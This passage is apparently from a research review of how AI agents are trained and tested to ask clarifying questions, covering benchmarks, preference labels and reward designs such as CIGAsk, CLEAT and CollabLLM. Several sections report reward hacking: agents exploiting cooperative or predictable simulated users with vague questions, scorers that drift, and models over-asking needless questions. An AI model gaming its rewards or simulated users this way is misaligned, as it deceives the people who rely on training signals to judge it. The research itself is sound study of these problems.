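Every task in HiL-Bench calls for at least one question. The benchmark excludes gaps that an experienced developer could fill by guessing, such as how many times to retry a failed connection, and includes only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. It can therefore show whether an agent asks too little or asks badly, but not whether it asks when it already has all the information it needs.

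*LHAW* deliberately includes harmless omissions. A language model removes details from a complete request, and agents attempt the incomplete version several times. If they always fail, in different ways, the omission is "outcome-critical". If they sometimes succeed and the results vary, it is "divergent". If they succeed every time, it is "benign", because they can work out the missing detail. If they always fail in the same way, the shorter request may be a different task. For example, removing the age limit from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

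The final set has 121 outcome-critical versions, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose these proportions, so the mix doesn't reflect how often real omissions matter. The method gives a rough measure of how much an answer helps, since an answer to a benign omission can't improve the result. That measure depends on the agents that made the attempts, though, and more omissions may be benign for a better agent.

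On a set of tool-use tasks with one detail missing, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5%, or 73.7% when it could ask a simulated user. With two details missing, the figures were 38.7% and 80.6%, a gain about three times as large. *LHAW* also reports the gain per question, but leaves comparing it with the burden on the user for future work.

A vague phrase such as "the file" could do more damage than deleting the detail, because agents tended to guess confidently at what the phrase meant. A missing detail was easier to notice.

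### What a late answer is worth

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 of the incomplete *LHAW* tasks. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, they received a user message with the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally takes with complete instructions. The experiment used four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the percentage of cases with at least one success in three attempts. A "goal" is what the agent should produce, an "input" is the data or file it should use, and a "constraint" is a rule it should follow.

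| Tasks | Missing detail | Complete from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use | Input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Software | Goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Software | Input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Software | Constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

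On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work added 38 points. After 30% it added 10, and after 70% nothing. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If 60% of them did, the answer is worth at most 40% of its initial value.

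The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. A programmer can rewrite code, and late answers kept much of their value on the software tasks. Learning the goal after 90% of the usual work still added 25 points, compared with 40 after 10%. According to the study's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but on software tasks even the latest answers added at least 12 points. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, which is probably why the software goal row falls to 67 and then rises to 81. Differences of that size between neighboring columns mean little.

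A late question wastes effort but is usually still worth asking if the agent can redo its work. The limit is more realistic for agents whose actions are hard to undo, such as sending emails or deleting files. Asking early is difficult in HiL-Bench because agents can discover most of the gaps only after looking around, so it makes sense for them to read first, then ask questions before they build.

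The models in the timing study didn't work that way. In 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, where they could ask questions at any point, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to Claude's questions.

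### How often deployed agents ask

The amount of missing information in a benchmark is set in advance, so benchmarks can't show how often information is missing in practice. Anthropic has published figures on this from 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to a chart caption reprinted by MarketNews. Claude asked questions more often as goals became more complex, and people interrupted it more often too. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary of the figures by the software company Cosmic.

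Only some of these stops were about an unclear request. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify something vague. If the same shares hold for the most complex goals, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns there, or 8% if choices between approaches count as well. People also interrupted Claude, and 32% of their interruptions supplied missing technical context, which is about another 2% of turns. In some of those turns, Claude might have got the same information sooner by asking.

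The figures don't show which questions were worth the interruption, or how often Claude guessed wrong and nobody stopped it. Public logs could help answer both questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, including 5,785 from *SWE-chat* (2026), with the developers' messages and the agents' replies and file edits. Researchers could search these sessions for guesses that developers later had to correct, and compare the work lost with the effort of answering a question.

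## Preference labels that judge a question by what follows it

Preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the responses people like better, may be one reason the GPT models asked so few questions in the April HiL-Bench tests.

People see two responses to the same request and label the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these labels to give every response a score. The usual formula links the scores to the labels:

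P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The assistant is then trained to produce responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. With either method, an assistant learns to ask questions only if the responses that ask them are preferred in the labeled pairs.

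### Why a question loses the comparison

In May 2024, GPT-4 answered "Who is the highest paid football player?" with two soccer players, Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema. Gemini answered with Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Neither model asked which sport the user meant. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that the usual preference labels are the cause.

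Suppose a rater who follows American football compares Gemini's answer with the question "Do you mean soccer or American football?" The first response is complete, while the second contains no answer. The rater doesn't see the answer the question would have led to, which is the only reason to ask it, so the label reflects the delay the question causes but none of its benefit.

Labeling one message at a time is still common. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with more than 6,400 contributors, raters compared only the assistant's last message, even in longer conversations.

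Language models that grade other models' responses show a similar tendency. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had a model score replies to underspecified requests from 1 to 10. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Of six ambiguous cases from the benchmark WildBench where one of the models asked for clarification, that model lost five. The lower scores aren't always mistakes, because covering every interpretation can be the better choice, as with REVOIR's film question. But a grader that sees only one message can't check whether the question would have led to a better answer.

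The same study found that reward models predict a clear winner even when raters disagree. If half the raters want the soccer player and half want the quarterback, the two responses should get nearly equal scores. But the gap between scores was about as large as for pairs on which raters agreed, so training on these scores teaches the assistant to commit to one interpretation.

### Does preference training reduce questions?

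The most direct test is in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had models take the supporter's part in 100 recorded emotional support conversations. They measured how often the models asked clarifying questions, asked follow-up questions or acknowledged what the other person had said, and whether the models did so at the same points as the human supporters.

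Training Mistral 7B to follow instructions had no clear effect on this agreement, but DPO then steadily reduced it. Correlations between the amount of training and agreement ranged from −0.70 to −0.89. The share of messages with a follow-up question fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, compared with 27.9% for people. Clarifying questions, which the study defines narrowly as checking what someone meant, were too rare to show a decline. They appeared in 0.5% of the model's messages before DPO and 0.9% after it, compared with 3.1% of people's messages.

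Llama 7B models trained on human feedback showed a similar pattern. DPO lowered the rate of the three behaviors by 12.1% on average, and an older reinforcement learning method lowered it by 7.0%. The labels are a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference data used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

Later studies confirm that models rarely ask clarifying questions but don't isolate the effect of preference training. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns in ChatGPT and Bing Chat logs, compared with 6% for users. However, people who played the assistant in another dataset also did so in only 2% of turns. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and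 none asked about more than roughly 5% of ambiguous questions. The paper attributes this to the rewards used in training but doesn't test that explanation.

Two papers from late 2026 give opposite impressions of how common clarifying questions are. *Let Me Clarify* calls them scarce in practice, while *Is That Clear?* describes assistants as increasingly asking them. The evidence that preference training itself reduces questions comes from two small, old models and may not hold for current ones.

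DPO can also encourage clarifying questions. When the preferred responses in *It Depends* (2025) included requests for clarification, DPO made the model clarify and hedge much more often in every language tested. The model then did so too often, and the paper recommends adding more examples in which a direct answer is preferred.

### Labels that wait for the final answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi simulate the next turns of a conversation before they assign a preference label. They take a question with several recorded answers and treat each answer as the one a different user wants. A model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer. For each user, a simulator replies to each clarifying question, and another model then answers the original question using that reply. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a clarifying question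 and the direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred. DPO then trains the assistant on pairs of these candidates.

One question in the paper is "When did the queen became queen of england?" Suppose three users ask it, one meaning Elizabeth II, one Victoria and one Anne. The assistant could answer "6 February 1952", which is right for Elizabeth, or ask which queen the user means. The table shows how many of the three users have the right date at each point.

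| Response | Right after the assistant's first message | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "6 February 1952" | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "Which queen do you mean?" | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A label based on the first message favors the date, while a label based on the outcome favors the question. In ordinary labeling, raters usually judge requests that someone else wrote, and most would probably think of Elizabeth, though a rater who was thinking of Victoria might still prefer a question to a wrong date.

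Now suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants the date of the accession or the coronation. All three users say the accession, and the model gives all of them Elizabeth's date. One user in three is satisfied, the same as with the direct answer, so the tie rule rejects the question.

The tie rule is the only penalty for asking. A question wins if it helps even one more user, however little that user needed the answer and however much the others minded being asked. The method also counts every recorded answer equally. If 90% of real users meant Elizabeth, asking would raise the share of satisfied users from 90% to 100%, a gain of 0.10. Equal counting puts the gain at two thirds. With a penalty of 0.20 for asking, the assistant should answer directly, but training on the label would teach it to ask.

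The recorded answers can be wrong too. When the paper's model asked this question and learned that the user meant Anne, it answered 8 March 1702, the day she became queen of England. The recorded answer was 1 May 1707, the day England and Scotland united, so the model's answer counted as an error.

### Better questions, but little skill in choosing when to ask

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, the dataset used in the INTENT-SIM tests. F1 here measures how well the answers given to all of a question's users match the recorded answers, and a perfect score is 100.

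| Training | How often it asks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | never | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Example questions only | always | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus a single-response reward model | always | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus future-turn labels | always | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Future-turn labels, free to ask or answer | 56% to 61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

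Future-turn labels beat the single-response reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But both versions always ask, so the comparison shows which labels lead to better questions, not whether single-response labels make a model answer when it should ask. The models that could choose whether to ask give some evidence that future-turn labels increase asking. They asked 12%, 40% and 43% of the time before preference training, and 56%, 57% and 61% after training with those labels.

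Some of the gain may come from hints in the simulated user's replies. A model trained on future-turn labels that always asked a clarifying question scored 11.4 to 12.5 points higher than direct answering on ambiguous questions. But it also gained 11.7 to 14.6 points on questions with only one recorded answer, where a user has nothing to clarify. The simulated user sees the right answer before replying. The evaluation threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give part of it away.

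In one example, the user asks how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. The assistant asks, "Which specific islands are you referring to?" The simulated user refers to "all the islands and islets that make up the country," and the model answers "607 islands and islet", exactly as recorded. Without this exchange, the model answered "600". A real user who didn't know the answer would be less likely to supply that wording.

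The problem may also affect training, since the simulated user that helped create the labels saw the answers too. Only about 10% of the training questions had more than one recorded answer. For the rest, a clarifying question could be preferred only if the reply helped the model find the single recorded answer, so the labels may have favored questions that draw out hints.

The models learned little about when not to ask. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same rate of asking. A separate classifier trained to detect ambiguity reached 59.0%.

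As with INTENT-SIM, matching those labels isn't the goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that their model still got more answers right than when the classifier decided whether to ask, with an F1 of 24.3 against 23.9. But random decisions reached 23.4, so choosing when to ask added only 0.9 points. With the other two models, it added 0.6 and 1.0.

### STaR-GATE: questions that make a good answer more likely

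Future-turn labels need a short answer that is either right or wrong. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on open-ended requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 sees a description of the user and writes an ideal personalized response. The assistant, Mistral 7B, doesn't see the description, so it has to ask a simulated user questions.

For each pair of a request and a user, the assistant holds ten conversations of up to three questions each. The best conversation is the one after which the original model gives the ideal response the highest probability. The assistant trains on the best conversations, then repeats the process. This method scores each conversation as a whole. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also rewards each question separately.

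After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Better questions explain only part of this improvement, most of which seems to have come from learning to use the answers. When the original model wrote the final responses using the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons against its own earlier responses, and only half after another round.

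Training on questions alone made the model worse. It lost the ability to respond and kept asking questions, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own final responses. Training it on GPT-4's ideal responses instead taught it to make up details about the user, because those responses used facts from the user's description that hadn't come up in the conversation.

STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to answer without asking, since every training conversation contains at least one question. Its score can also reward a question that raises the probability of the right answer, say from 10% to 30%, even if the model still answers incorrectly. In the AmbigQA experiment, Zhang and colleagues got an F1 of 27.2 with Llama 2 using a similar likelihood score, compared with 32.8 when they checked the final answers. With Llama 3, the gap was only 0.6 points.

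### CollabLLM: subtracting the length of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, compare all kinds of responses, including questions, drafts and suggestions, by simulating what would happen next. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and the conversation then gets a score:

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Task success might be whether the final code passes its tests. Length is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the conversation, and λ sets how much each token counts. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A response's reward is its average score over the simulated continuations.

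In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response provides code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks which tools and settings the user wants. The code gets a higher helpfulness rating when each message is rated by itself. Both responses score 0 on task success at that point, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the simulation continues for two or three turns, the question gets a much higher reward because it leads to code that works.

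The length penalty can favor asking, since a short question takes less reading than a long draft that misses the point. Once the penalty reaches 1, extra length doesn't increase it. But like REVOIR's penalty, it doesn't count the interruption caused by a question, and the engagement rating can reward a question that improves nothing.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The prompted model solved 11.0% of coding problems and 12.5% of math problems, while the model trained with their online version of DPO solved 13.0% and 16.5%. Its math conversations were also 18% shorter. The 18.5% gain in task performance that the paper highlights is relative. The absolute gains in coding and math are 2 and 4 percentage points.

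The trained model also asked clarifying questions more often on a test it hadn't trained for, which mixed ambiguous and clear questions about a passage.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

CollabLLM distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous user questions better than the original Llama, but it also asked nearly three times as many needless clarifying questions. If 10 of every 100 user questions were ambiguous, it would ask roughly 4 more useful clarifying questions than Llama and 16 more needless ones. The change would be worthwhile only if the benefit of each useful question were more than about five times the burden of asking one.

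### CollabLLM with real users

CollabLLM was also tested with 201 online workers. Each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants, without knowing which. The assistants were the original Llama, Llama prompted to ask questions, and CollabLLM.

CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Of its users, 57% rated their document very good, compared with 39% for the original. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. One user of the prompted version complained of getting "the same questions over and over", and one CollabLLM user had to repeat information.

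Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how CollabLLM would do with someone who wanted one quick answer. They also rated their own documents. If developers use such ratings as training labels, the labels could reward questions that leave users more satisfied but less careful, as in *Is That Clear?* Checking the final result against what the user wanted, as Zhang and colleagues do with recorded answers, avoids this problem.

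## Rewarding each question for the information it brings

Future-turn labels and CollabLLM judge a response by how the conversation ends, but the ending depends on more than any single question. Suppose a financial table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" In one training attempt, the assistant asks which year the user means, then reads the wrong row and scores 0. In another, it asks, "Could you provide more context?", learns nothing, happens to pick the right year and scores 1. If only the final answer earns a reward, the assistant learns to ask the vague question.

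Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several conversations about the same request and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes everything the assistant wrote in an above-average conversation more likely, including any useless questions. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the term "honorable failures" for conversations in which the assistant asks a good question but still fails. If every conversation in the group fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from any of them.

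The usual solution is to give each question its own reward. InfoPO bases this reward on how much the user's reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. Other methods measure the reply's effect on the right answer, the user's goal or the result of the task.

### CIGAsk: did the reply make the right answer more likely?

CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues introduced in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* in September 2026, uses a frozen copy of the model to score each reply. The copy computes the probability of the right answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply blanked out:

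reward for a question = 0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)]

Suppose the frozen model gives the right figure a probability of 0.20 without the reply and 0.60 with the reply "as of December 31, 2019". The log probability rises by ln 3, or about 1.10, and CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.33. If a confusing reply lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.15, the reward is −0.09. CIGAsk limits the change in log probability to between −0.5 and 2.0 before multiplying, so the reward for one question is always between −0.15 and 0.60.

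The copy is frozen because the scores would otherwise change along with the model. The same question and reply could then earn different rewards at different stages of training, and the model could raise its reward without asking better questions.

This reward applies only when the model asks something, and training compares it with the rewards of other questions about the same request. It therefore teaches the model which questions are better, but not whether to ask. A separate bonus at the end of the conversation does that, using labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear:

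| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and answering directly earns −0.3p. Based on the bonus alone, asking is better when p is above one third.

### Results on ambiguous and clear requests

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 15,087 questions about financial tables and text from the PACIFIC dataset, where 16% of questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o simulated the user. The table gives results on 1,952 other questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the recorded one. All the trained versions also received a reward for the final answer.

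| Version | F1 | F1 when it asked | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose, no training | 48.1 | 41.8 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Final-answer reward only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus information reward | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus both (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
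| CIGAsk without freezing the scorer | 60.7 | 35.9 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| CIGAsk with Gemma 2 9B | 77.4 | 74.9 | 81.3% | 3.1% |

The bonus controls how often the model asks, and the information reward improves what it asks. With the bonus alone, the model sought clarification on more than four times as many ambiguous questions as with the information reward alone, but its F1 was only 0.8 points higher. The information reward mattered more for a 3-billion-parameter model. Without it, that model asked roughly as often, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero.

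CIGAsk asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and because most questions in the dataset are clear, most of its requests would be needless. Out of 100 questions, the Qwen model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. With the same rewards, Gemma would ask about 13 of the ambiguous questions and only 3 of the clear ones, so the rewards alone don't determine how often a model over-asks. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

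On two general trivia sets that weren't used in training, the Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions in one and 9.4% in the other. Some of its clarifying questions were reasonable, such as asking which year someone meant by "who won oscar for best director this month".

### Rewarding a clearer picture of the user's goal

A customer's request to an agent often has no single right answer to score, but a benchmark can include a written description of what the customer wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reward a question by how much the exchange raises the probability of that description:

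reward = average of ln P(each token of the goal, after the exchange) − the same average before it

In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones in a larger size and pay with a particular gift card. The assistant earns a reward of 0 if it doesn't ask a question. If it asks the customer to confirm the new shoes, the average falls from −3.26 to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer names the gift card and the average rises from −3.26 to −2.62. The reward is 0.65, so each token of the goal has become nearly twice as likely on average.

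A small separate model, based on Qwen3 1.7B, learns to write these questions. Each time the agent uses a tool, this model determines whether the user gets a question. Deng and colleagues trained it on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, then tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. That average weights the two sets of tasks equally, and counting every task equally lowers the gain from 3.7 points to about 2.6. Depending on the weighting, the agents completed one more task for every 30 to 45 questions.

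Better questions couldn't have helped one of these agents, Qwen3 8B, much more. It completed 15.4% of tasks without clarification, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start. Most of its failures evidently had other causes. Training did make the questioner more selective, reducing the questions it asked with this agent from 4.2 to 1.3 per task.

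Deng and colleagues score the exchange with the model they are training, which Li and colleagues warn against. Their average reward nevertheless rose steadily. The two results may be compatible, since Deng and colleagues' model only asks questions and leaves the task to another agent, while CIGAsk's model also has to answer. But the rising reward doesn't rule out drift in the scorer, which could itself raise the reward.

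### CLEAT: comparing a question with carrying on

Both of these rewards measure information, whereas *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much a question improves the task's result.

At some point in a conversation, a fixed model lists up to six missing pieces of information. The system then runs the rest of the conversation five times for the same simulated user. In two runs, the agent carries on as it normally would. Two more begin with a question the system expects to be useful, and one begins with a question about something else on the list. Suppose the agent scores 0.4 and 0.6 when it carries on, and 0.7 and 0.9 after asking about the travel date. The question is worth the difference between the two averages, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

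This differs from the textbook value of information in two ways. The agent can still ask its own questions when it carries on, so a question gets credit only for what it adds beyond that. The agent may also misuse the answer, as Llama 2 did in the translation test, so the value can be negative even when there is no penalty for asking.

Five runs give a very rough estimate of a question's value. On a pass-or-fail task, the estimate can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. CLEAT therefore trains a small predictor, called the controller, on many such comparisons. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The same runs also train the agent to do the task.

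The controller keeps learning because the agent does. The value of a question rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at working without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller early in training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests. CIGAsk's frozen scorer keeps the reward stable, but it can't account for such changes because it scores each reply by how informative it would have been for the original model.

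With Qwen3 4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the paper's tests. In simulated travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Without the controller, the agent still scored 59.5%, so most of the improvement came from the trained agent.

On IN3, the benchmark of vague instructions used to test CLAIM, CLEAT asked about 85.6% of vague requests and made the right decision on 83.95% of all requests. The best alternative was right on 77.5%. These figures are consistent with three runs on 95 vague and 13 clear requests, in which case CLEAT would have asked about roughly 28% of the clear ones. Like CLAIM, CLEAT scored below the 88% that an assistant would get by asking about every request. IN3 can therefore show that a model has learned to ask, but it is a weak test of whether the model avoids asking when a request is clear.

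### AskBench: fixed rewards and over-asking

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, set their rewards by hand. Their benchmark, AskBench, was first posted in February 2026. It takes ordinary exam questions and either removes necessary details or adds false claims, then lists the points that the assistant must settle before answering. In training, a language model acts as a judge and assigns a reward to each turn:

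| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks a question that misses every listed point | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the points | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

With these numbers, asking scores better than answering on every turn but the last. A question certain to miss loses only 0.8, while an early answer loses 2.0 even if it is right. In a three-turn conversation, two useless questions followed by a right answer total −0.6, which is still better than a right answer on the first turn. As written, the rule also rewards a question about a listed point that the user has already settled.

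A heavy penalty for answering at once makes sense when every request lacks something. But the training included no complete questions, only altered ones, so nothing taught the model to recognize a request it could answer immediately. The effect shows on IN3, though Zhao and colleagues' percentages there correspond to only 17 vague and 8 clear requests.

| Model | Right answers when details are missing | Kept asking after every point was settled | Asked about vague IN3 requests | Answered clear IN3 requests directly |
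|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 33.2% | 0.3% | 11 of 17 | 8 of 8 |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 3.0% | 16 of 17 | 5 of 8 |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 14.1% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 8 |

In 46.3% of conversations about questions with false claims, the model trained on such claims kept asking after it had settled every point, compared with 0.8% before training. Zhao and colleagues describe the change on IN3 as a more cautious bias that developers can tune, but they didn't test other reward values.

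Accuracy improved a great deal, but not only because the model asked better clarifying questions. Training on questions with missing details also raised its accuracy on complete medical exam questions from 65.3% to 93.6%. The complete questions left nothing to clarify, so the model must have become better at answering them or at satisfying the judge.

Many models ask too few questions by default, which may be why designers push them so hard to ask more. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a follow-up question about fewer than 11% of incomplete requests. The paper's training method rewards each question for the details it recovers and for how well the conversation turns out, but subtracts a penalty for every turn. A question that recovers nothing scores one turn's penalty below the average for that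 point in the conversation. The trained model asked about more than 88% of vague requests, and the paper reports no over-asking on complete ones.

CLEAT can subtract a penalty for each question too, but Huang and colleagues set it to zero unless the benchmark specifies one. With no penalty, a question with a predicted benefit of 0.01 counts as worth asking, however busy the user is. CIGAsk penalizes needless questions about clear requests, but it gives the same bonus for asking one useful question about an ambiguous request as for asking three. Deng and colleagues' reward discourages some useless questions because irrelevant text makes the goal slightly harder to predict, but the −0.05 in the sneaker example doesn't account for the customer's time.

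### Questions that suit the simulated user

A model can also learn in training what works on its simulated user rather than on a person. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used τ-Bench's standard simulated customer, which is cooperative. When the model asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer revealed the next part of the hidden goal. The model soon asked little else, because the question earned high rewards without requiring it to work out what was missing.

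They then trained with a stricter simulated customer, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or a request to be more specific. They kept the cooperative customer for the final tests, so the gain on τ-Bench wasn't limited to the simulator used in training. Li and colleagues' simulated user also resists vague questions and must not state any figures from the table.

A simulated user may still give hints despite strict instructions. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model with CIGAsk on AmbigNQ, a set of mostly ambiguous trivia questions. It gave exactly the recorded answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the untrained model answering directly. Learning which interpretation the user means doesn't give a model facts it lacks, so the simulated replies may have revealed more than the interpretation. Training on similar questions may also explain part of the gain.

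A simulated user who gives poor answers causes the opposite problem, because good questions earn no reward. When Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, the share of ambiguous questions that CIGAsk asked about fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. They checked eight of this user's replies by hand, and only one matched the intended meaning. When asked which period it meant, for example, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019" instead of the first to the second quarter. A 7-billion-parameter user got all eight right and led to nearly the same results as GPT-4o.

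Simulated users are easier for an agent to exploit when their replies are predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained one agent with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied and another with a user who replied more freely. The first agent kept earning high rewards in training while it got worse at the tasks themselves, apparently because it had learned which phrasings got favorable replies. The second agent's performance held up better. Real people vary more than either simulated user, but none of these training methods has been tested on them.

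### Information that doesn't change the outcome

Rewards for information can also favor questions whose answers don't affect what the agent should do. In Huang and colleagues' example, knowing a traveler's favorite airline can't help the agent choose between two flights on the same airline, but knowing when the traveler has to arrive by can.

Deng and colleagues' reward is the most exposed to this problem because it weights every token of the customer's goal equally. A detail the agent doesn't need gets as much reward as one that decides the outcome, if both raise the likelihood of the description by the same amount.

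Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters by using an estimate of information gain, instead of the controller's predictions, to decide which questions CLEAT tried out in training. Compared with no guidance, this helped in four of six tests but lowered the success rate by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecom tasks. They suggest that informative questions used up turns the agent needed to complete the task, but the evidence of harm is weak because results on those two tasks varied by two to three points between runs. The controller's predictions beat the information-based guidance in all six tests.

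They also trained Qwen3 4B with their own version of Deng and colleagues' reward. The model scored 43.8% on travel planning, slightly above the 42.3% for training on final results alone. On retail tasks it scored 18.0%, below both the 27.5% for training on final results alone and the 20.9% for the untrained model. This suggests that rewarding information is less dependable than the ICML results imply, though it doesn't contradict the gains on the original benchmark, because a rival team implemented the reward and used a different model.

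CIGAsk avoids the airline problem, because a reply that has no bearing on the right answer earns nothing. But its reward depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on whether the model's answer changes. A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 3% earns 0.33, even though the model will almost certainly still be wrong. A reply that raises it from 50% to 90% earns only 0.18, although it adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a right answer, 20 times as much as the first reply.

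## An image assistant trained to recover missing details

A single reward for the whole conversation can also work if it measures more than whether one final answer is right. In October 2026, researchers at BITS Pilani, MIT and Dartmouth College tried this with image requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They hid some of the details in complete descriptions of photographs and trained an assistant to find them by asking questions. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers.

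### From a photograph to a reward

The photographs come from DOCCI, a dataset of images with long descriptions written by people. A language model splits each description into single facts and writes a yes-or-no check for each. The researchers kept the 479 descriptions with at least 20 facts and set aside 78 of them for testing. They hid between 1 and 15 facts per description, choosing important ones more often, and had the model turn the remaining facts into a short request.

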